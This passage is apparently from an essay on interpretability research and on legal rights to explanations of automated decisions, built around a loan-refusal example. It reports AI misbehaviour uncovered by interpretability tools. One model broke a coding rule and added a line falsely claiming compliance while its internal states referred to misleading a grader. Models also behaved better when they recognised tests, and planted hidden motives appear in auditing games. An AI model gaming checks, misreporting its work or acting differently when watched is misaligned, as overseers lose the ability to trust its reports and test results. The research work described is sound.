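- Ordinary probes also did worse on new requests when they read the rebuilt internal states instead of the original ones.

The last result is the most damaging, because it suggests that the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information. The features did help the DeepMind team spot accidental differences in its data, such as prompts from one source that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

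Anthropic still uses interpretability features to assess its models. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of unofficial notes on the company's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, an automated system monitored samples of text from the model's training using features related to deception, distress and cheating. This seems sensible, since nobody could read all the text and a feature that catches some of the bad cases is useful.

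### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such connections in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their simplest example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas.

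1. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features do the work of the original's ordinary layers. The parts that move information from one word to another, called attention, stay as they were.
2. They ran the sentence through it and recorded which features were active. Wherever the replacement differed from the original, they added an error term to make up the difference.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has weight 0.4, for instance, it contributes 0.8.
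4. They dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. What remained was a diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin".
5. They tested the diagram on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

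The last step makes this much better evidence than a plausible story about the features, because the original model could have kept answering "Austin". The diagram also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. In another example, the model was completing a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the line that ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model improvised in the other poems or their features missed the plan.

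"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method, attribution graphs, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the paper's case studies were chosen from the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a later attempt to automate the grouping, gives some idea of the size of the gaps. On two circuits for easy questions about capitals, its diagrams averaged 0.83 on one standard measure and 0.53 on a stricter one. The stricter measure is roughly the share of influence that travels from prompt to answer through features alone, so by that measure nearly half of the influence passed through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

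### Having a model describe internal states

The newest methods describe a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that takes another model's internal state as input and answers questions about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about a hidden instruction. The oracle is easy to use, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

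Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the question. They make two altered copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an internal state into a few short paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the internal state. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds. The usual measure of success is

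fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean state)

It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. For three Claude models, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped Anthropic explain a fault during its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was really Russian. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

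Interpretability methods are also used to find things that a model represents but doesn't write down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against macros, a kind of shorthand in code, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading a grader, but its written output didn't.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude never voiced this suspicion in the destructive coding test. In an auditing game with a planted motive, AI auditors who had the autoencoders' descriptions but not the training data found the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the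 descriptions.

These are probably the strongest results so far in explaining a leading model to its own developer. The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the rhyming example, one mentioned a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld's deeper objection is that the training rewards a description for identifying an internal state, not for explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer writes of the refused applicant, "She moved recently, and the model is treating her as a fraud risk." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the reconstruction would be about as good even if the second half were false or referred to students instead of fraud.

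Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings about suspected tests. For example, when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, signs of suspicion tended to become rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the model's internal state recorded only that a prompt looked artificial. They are right that the checks don't establish what the model believes. But the model's internal states differ between tests and real use, which is already a warning that test results may not carry over.

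The objection is most serious when there is no other way to check a description. Anyone can look for bad training examples once a description has suggested them, but there may be no independent evidence to compare with a claim that a model has a hidden goal.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network, even in tests of cause and effect.

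The small network that flags people who changed their job or their home but not both shows how this can happen. It computes y = u₁ − 2u₂, where

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the bank flags everyone with y above ½. On one explanation, u₁ counts the changes, and the network subtracts 2 if there were two. On another, u₁ records only whether there was any change (1 and 2 both mean "yes"), u₂ records whether both changes occurred, and the network flags people who had any change but not both.

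An engineer could try to decide between the two explanations by taking u₁ = 2 from an applicant with both changes and putting it into the calculation for an applicant who only moved house, where u₂ = 0. Then y = 2, and the network flags her. Both explanations predict this, the first because the count is now two with nothing to subtract, and the second because "any" is present without "both". They also agree about the decision for every other swap.

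This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the one true algorithm inside a network, but it matters less to a court, which needs only what the surviving explanations have in common. For the loan model, they agree on which applicants are flagged and which facts about them matter. If two explanations differed on whether an applicant's address mattered, the engineers could change the address and check whether the result changed. A dispute over a model's objective would be harder to settle, because the competing explanations may differ only in situations that nobody has tested. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large model, and checking even one against every possible input may be computationally hard.

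### Unexplained remainders and missed findings

A high fraction of variance explained can hide a large gap. Imagine a layer whose internal states vary a lot in one direction, with a variance of 9, and a little in another, with a variance of 1. A description that captures the first perfectly and ignores the second explains

1 − 1/10 = 0.9

of the variance. If the loan decision depends only on the second direction, the description says nothing useful about it. The autoencoders that lost information about harmful requests may have had this problem. Among the three Claude models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest fraction explained and the best results on four of five tests of whether the descriptions were informative (though the models differ in other ways), so the figure is a poor guide in the other direction too.

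Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually checked 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript for signs that the model suspected a test. If only one token in 100 carried such a sign, they would miss all of them with a probability of

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

On a test that gives the model a reason to commit blackmail, their method detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it. The choice of layer also matters. In the game with the planted motive, a verbalizer that read a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, but one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle can fail to report particular concepts even when the internal state contains them.

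The game's results also suggest that a clean report is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw. As a rough estimate, if one model in five has a hidden flaw, and auditors find 13.5% of the flaws and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw only from 20% to about 18%.

### Enough to act on

Google DeepMind's team responded to results like these in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) by giving up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now picks a concrete task, tries simple methods first, and measures whether they help. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, argued for the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using an example from Anthropic. Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

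In that example, Anthropic ran its usual misbehaviour tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal states connected with this recognition and subtracted it, as the engineers above subtracted the district. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had not explained how the model recognises a test or why it misbehaves, but they had learned enough to distrust the original result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this kind of understanding "highly-incomplete but useful".

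One commenter on the post felt that much of the field had given up, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned their discoveries around such tasks. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps. The post doesn't rule out the more ambitious research succeeding with more time.

Partial knowledge of a model is enough for some decisions but not others. A company can postpone a release, correct its training data or distrust a test result because of one confirmed finding, even if much of the model remains unexplained. But to certify that the model has no hidden flaw, the company would need to know that the unexplained part is harmless, which none of these methods can establish. The refused applicant needs to show only that her old address counted against her, and a probe with a follow-up test might be enough for that.

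Most of the gains are also limited to one behaviour of one model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems. The Dallas diagram doesn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, let alone how its successors do. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a verbalizer trained on one version of a model seems to work on closely related versions, though they did not study this carefully. So far, researchers have made particular facts about particular models less opaque, but a newly trained model still starts out mostly unexplained.

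### When the interpreter is another AI system

People could not examine 30 million features by hand. Describing each internal state in about 500 tokens would turn a 10,000-token transcript into five million tokens of description, or some 250 hours of reading. Researchers therefore leave much of the work to language models. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, copies of Claude described the internal states, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted the audits, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first checked Opus's grading against their own on 22 of the reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers it likely that only models interpreting earlier models can make the largest systems completely transparent.

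Humphreys's definitions allow for non-human knowers. Suppose an AI system came to understand the loan model completely, but its explanation of the model ran to a billion words. If the AI system counts as an expert, the loan model changes from absolutely opaque to relatively opaque, and every human, including the model's engineers, is an outsider.

For accountability, it seems better to count only people as experts, since an AI system can't answer to a court or a regulator. The definition of absolute opacity still includes the system as one of the present methods that human experts may use. The system reduces absolute opacity when those experts learn something relevant that they could not have found out before.

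When an AI system does the interpretability research, whether experts understand the model better depends on whether they can check the explanation they are given. Valsorda could confirm Claude's answer about the seeds of the NIST curves himself, and now people know it. The faulty training examples behind the Russian answers were also easy to recognise once somebody looked. An explanation a billion words long would be too long for people to check, so they would have to trust the AI system because of its record, as they trust the loan model because of its test results. They would then have one more opaque system to vouch for.

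An interpreter's track record would have to come from models with known flaws, such as those in auditing games. The interpreter might also share the weaknesses of the model it studies, particularly if it began as a copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be honest about a deceptive model, because training rewards the verbalizer for conveying as much of the internal state as possible. They concede that the verbalizer is a black box too, and that nobody can tell which part of an internal state led to a given sentence.

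### Who has the tools

All these methods need the model's internal states, and most also need its weights. Only the developers of the leading commercial models have these for their own models, but outsiders can apply the methods to models whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained verbalizers for such models, and Neuronpedia (2026) offers a website where anyone can try them. Training a verbalizer for Gemma 3, a public model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips, not counting the preparatory training. At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost about $1,700, which a university could afford. To do the same for Claude, a university would need Anthropic to give it access.

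Outsiders can't always repeat even the simpler parts of a developer's experiments. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but gave an even one when hidden instructions rewarded even numbers. Anthropic's researchers note that this doesn't seem to happen through the model's public interface. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that some of the system card's main results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't get. It adds that such practices are common among developers and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

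Interpretability research can reduce absolute opacity and increase relative opacity at the same time. If nobody can say why a loan model gave an applicant a score of 0.794, her expert and the firm's engineers are equally ignorant. Once the engineers have a probe that shows the effect of her district, they know something her expert doesn't.

On balance this is an improvement for the applicant, because there is now a result that a court can order the firm to disclose. It also weakens the firm's excuse that it could not have known, especially if the firm had the tool and chose not to run it. But besides the weights, her expert would need the firm's trained autoencoders, labelled examples and records of failed attempts. Without them, he might spend months rebuilding what the engineers already have, and he would see only the findings they chose to publish.

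## Whether explanations make systems clearer to users

The software firm's engineers may discover that the applicant's old district counted against her, but she won't know unless somebody tells her. People assessed by a model are rarely told anything about its internal states. They usually get either feature scores, which measure how much each fact about them mattered, or a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the outcome. Software can produce both by running the model on many altered applications and comparing the outputs, so a bank can offer these explanations even if nobody understands its model.

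### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose the loan model has only two inputs and computes

score = 0.494 + 0.006s + 0.1a + 0.014sa

Here s is the number of thousands by which an applicant's income falls short of 30,000, and a is 1 if her address is in a district with many immigrants and 0 if it is not. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.74. The applicant earns 20,000 and the bank has her old address, which is in such a district, so s = 10, a = 1, and her score is

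0.494 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.794

To find a counterfactual, the bank's computer can raise the applicant's income by 1,000 at a time. An extra 2,000 gives a score of 0.754, which is still too high, and an extra 3,000 gives 0.734. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income. If her new address is in another kind of district, she would also have got the loan on her present income with the right address, which would have given a score of 0.554. If the bank mentions only her income, she may look for a better-paid job instead of correcting the address on her form.

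Feature scores divide up the difference between her score and someone else's. An applicant who earns 30,000 and lives in another kind of district scores 0.494, which is 0.3 lower. If the computer switches to her income first, the score rises by 0.06, and switching to her address then adds 0.24. In the other order, the address adds 0.1 and the income 0.2. A popular method called SHAP averages over all the orders:

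income: (0.06 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.13

address: (0.24 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.17

She now learns that her address mattered more than her income, which might help her find the mistake. But this result depends on whom she is compared with. Someone who lives in the same district and earns 30,000 scores 0.594. Compared with that person, her income accounts for the whole difference of 0.2 and her address for none of it. A bank that preferred not to discuss addresses could choose this comparison without giving her any false numbers.

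Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and even one method can give several explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou call this the disagreement problem. Machine Learning for Science (2022) argues that explanation algorithms therefore fall short in adversarial situations, such as when someone wants to contest a decision.

Neither kind of explanation reveals the most troubling thing about this formula, which is that each missing thousand of income adds 0.02 to the score in an immigrant district but only 0.006 elsewhere. The applicant also does not learn whether people like her really default more often, or how often the model is wrong. And the counterfactual may no longer hold by the time she earns the extra 3,000, because the bank could retrain the model before then.

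### What the law entitles her to

EU law gives some affected people a right to an explanation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so it did not explain the refusal.

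Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The refused applicant would probably qualify, because the loan officer simply followed the bank's cut-off.

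The court ruled that she is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A mathematical formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step. The company must meet it even if the calculation is complex. National courts may, however, accept a counterfactual, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

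A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that trade secrets normally defeat a request for an explanation, but the European Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow it.

This right presupposes that someone can explain the decision. The makers of a scorecard can do so easily, but perhaps nobody can state the principles a large neural network applied. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so one that took the ruling strictly would have to choose a model it can explain or stop automating the decision. Counterfactuals are easier to provide, because they require only someone who can run the model again, though even that is impossible if the bank has deleted the version that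 scored her. Courts may also disagree about when a counterfactual is enough, because it is debatable whether one describes any principle at all.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes with a model's help. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the deployer to explain such a decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. Because the deployer must give the explanation, a bank that bought its model needs the developer's help to provide it.

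It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list it among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to this group until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

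BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, warns that Article 86 could become a formality without official guidelines. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise violations, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. Feature scores and counterfactuals would reveal little about these violations. Most of the evidence is in the records of the bank and the software firm, so they could disclose it even if the model remained opaque to all experts.

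### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A good explanation would make people trust a model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. In experiments, explanations often increase trust in both cases. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference. When the AI is better at the task, people can improve on its results only if they know which answers to overrule, and explanations apparently did not help them enough to do this.

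*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model added an explanation, participants relied more on its answers, including incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent, because both gave them something they could check.

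*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the full workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The extra information seems to have overloaded them.

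Participants in these studies used a system with little at stake, whereas a refused applicant has a strong reason to look for errors. She can check whether the system has her correct address, but she cannot tell whether 0.17 is the right number for it. An explanation is therefore more likely to help her find a mistake in her data than a fault in the model.

### When the explainer has something to hide

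Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its own decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and then blames something else. A bank could do the same in three steps:

1. The real model uses the applicant's address and refuses her.
2. The bank builds a substitute model that ignores addresses but also refuses her.
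3. It explains the substitute's decision, perhaps as "we refuse everyone who earns less than 23,000".

A company that uses an applicant's address to decide her case can hide this by giving her an explanation based on a different model, one that ignores addresses but reaches the same decision. The explanation fits everything she can observe. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that such a model exists for any single decision. Half of all possible models that ignore addresses would agree with the real one about her, since each must either accept or refuse her. However skilled she is, she could not detect the substitution from one decision and one explanation.

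Two applicants might detect a false explanation by comparing their cases. If another woman who earns 20,000 got the loan, and differs from the first only in her address, the stated rule cannot be the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that every model that uses a hidden factor has at least one such pair. Finding a pair proves that the explanation was false, but failing to find one does not prove that it was true.

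Le Merrer and Trédan tested how rare pairs of profiles that reveal a fake explanation are, using 30 small neural networks trained on data about 1,000 customers of a German bank. They replaced details in real customers' profiles with those of other customers. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. A tester would need to try about 106 random pairs in the first case and about 1,700 in the second to have a 99% chance of finding one that reveals the fake. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.) Stronger discrimination is easier to find, and if a bank decided by sex alone, any pair of a man and a woman would reveal it. But an ordinary applicant has only their own refusal to examine, and a company can block anyone who sends it too many queries.

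Third parties can test an explanation in ways that a single applicant cannot. Campaign groups already test nightclubs for discrimination by sending people who differ only in skin colour. Customers could pool their results, though they would have to tell one another about their savings and jobs. A court or regulator with access to the model can rerun one application thousands of times, changing the details, to check whether the explanation matches what the model does.

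The Austrian court's expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case wanted something similar. Besides the formula and the values behind the woman's score, the expert asked for a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Other people's scores would have let the woman test whether the agency had told her the truth. Under the EU court's ruling, such data go to the authority or court first, and she may never see them. She gets an explanation she can understand, but somebody else may have to check whether it is true. That check works only if the agency hands over the model that scored her, so it depends on reliable logs.

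Deceptive explanations of news headlines changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, for which Danry and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 judgements from 589 people. The deceptive explanations also misled people more than an incorrect "true" or "false" label with no explanation. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, but the bank's false rule about incomes below 23,000 contains no logical mistake.

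### Who needs which explanation

Zednik would give different people different explanations. Borrowing from David Marr, who studied vision, Zednik separates questions about what a system computes, why that computation makes sense in its surroundings, and how the system carries it out. The officer who types in the application mainly asks what goes in and what comes out. The auditor and the applicant ask the why question, which is about the facts in the world that the score reflects. Only the developers need to know how the model works inside, because they have to repair it.

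On this view, an applicant can find a model transparent without looking inside it if she can connect her score to facts about her life. This kind of explanation can also reveal that a model bases its output on the wrong thing. In a well-known story, probably apocryphal, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, would have highlighted the clouds.

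Suresh and colleagues object that roles are a poor guide to what people need. Almost everyone connected with a model may want to know whether it is biased, and an auditor may need details that role-based schemes reserve for developers. The objection is stronger because explanations can be faked. An applicant may ask only why a bank refused her, but she can't rely on the answer unless someone on her side knows how the model works or can at least test it.

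In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) suggest giving each audience its own view of shared evidence. They add that the person and the purpose affect what counts as adequate understanding, but not what is true. At the bank, the applicant might see the facts that raised her score, while the auditor might see the formula and the refusal rates. If both views came from the same records, the auditor could also check what the bank had told the applicant. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the idea on users.

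### Dependence on the state and on experts

In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, which is mainly about governments that use machine learning, Zeynep Pamuk is more sceptical about what explanations do for people. A counterfactual gives a person the power to change an outcome, but also gives the state power over her. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved house and stopped drinking. The parents have little choice but to comply, and they cannot judge whether the advice makes sense or know why the system picked those changes from many possible ones. Human officials make such demands too, but parents can argue with them.

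Most citizens cannot interpret a model's parameters or feature scores, so detailed disclosure makes them depend on experts to explain it. Officials often need these experts too, and tend to hire them from the companies that build the systems. The experts gain influence over both the government and the public without being clearly accountable to either.

Pamuk proposes that officials justify the system as a whole to the public, including what it optimises, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. For the loan model, this would mean explaining why the bank refuses so many people from certain districts. The applicant could judge that explanation without knowing what a feature score is.

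The argument for public justification is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, as with child protection, and weaker for a bank with competitors. Public justification would still depend on experts, because someone has to calculate the refusal rates. But a newspaper, a university and a regulator could each check those rates if they had the data, and their results would not depend on the choice of explanation method. Justifying the whole system also does not replace explaining individual decisions, because a bank could have excellent reasons for its lending policy and still have the wrong address for an applicant.

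### How research findings reach the applicant

Interpretability research rarely reaches affected people directly. A probe's result would mean nothing to a loan applicant. Descriptions of a model's internal states in ordinary sentences are easier to read, but she could not tell which are false. Someone first has to confirm the finding and turn it into a statement such as "your old address raised your score". If the bank's own engineers do this, she again has to trust an interested party.

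A better option is an expert who acts for the user or is appointed by a court. The expert can ask for the probe, repeat the test and tell her what the result means for her case. The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria makes this easier because a company can no longer keep its trade secrets from the court. Using an expert may still be slow and expensive. The EU court ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the agency owed the woman an explanation, in a dispute over €10 a month.

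Many findings probably never reach the people they concern. Suppose the software firm's engineers discover the effect of the district, retrain the model without addresses, and tell nobody outside the firm. Later applicants get fairer decisions without knowing why. The woman the bank already refused still believes she needed to earn 3,000 more.
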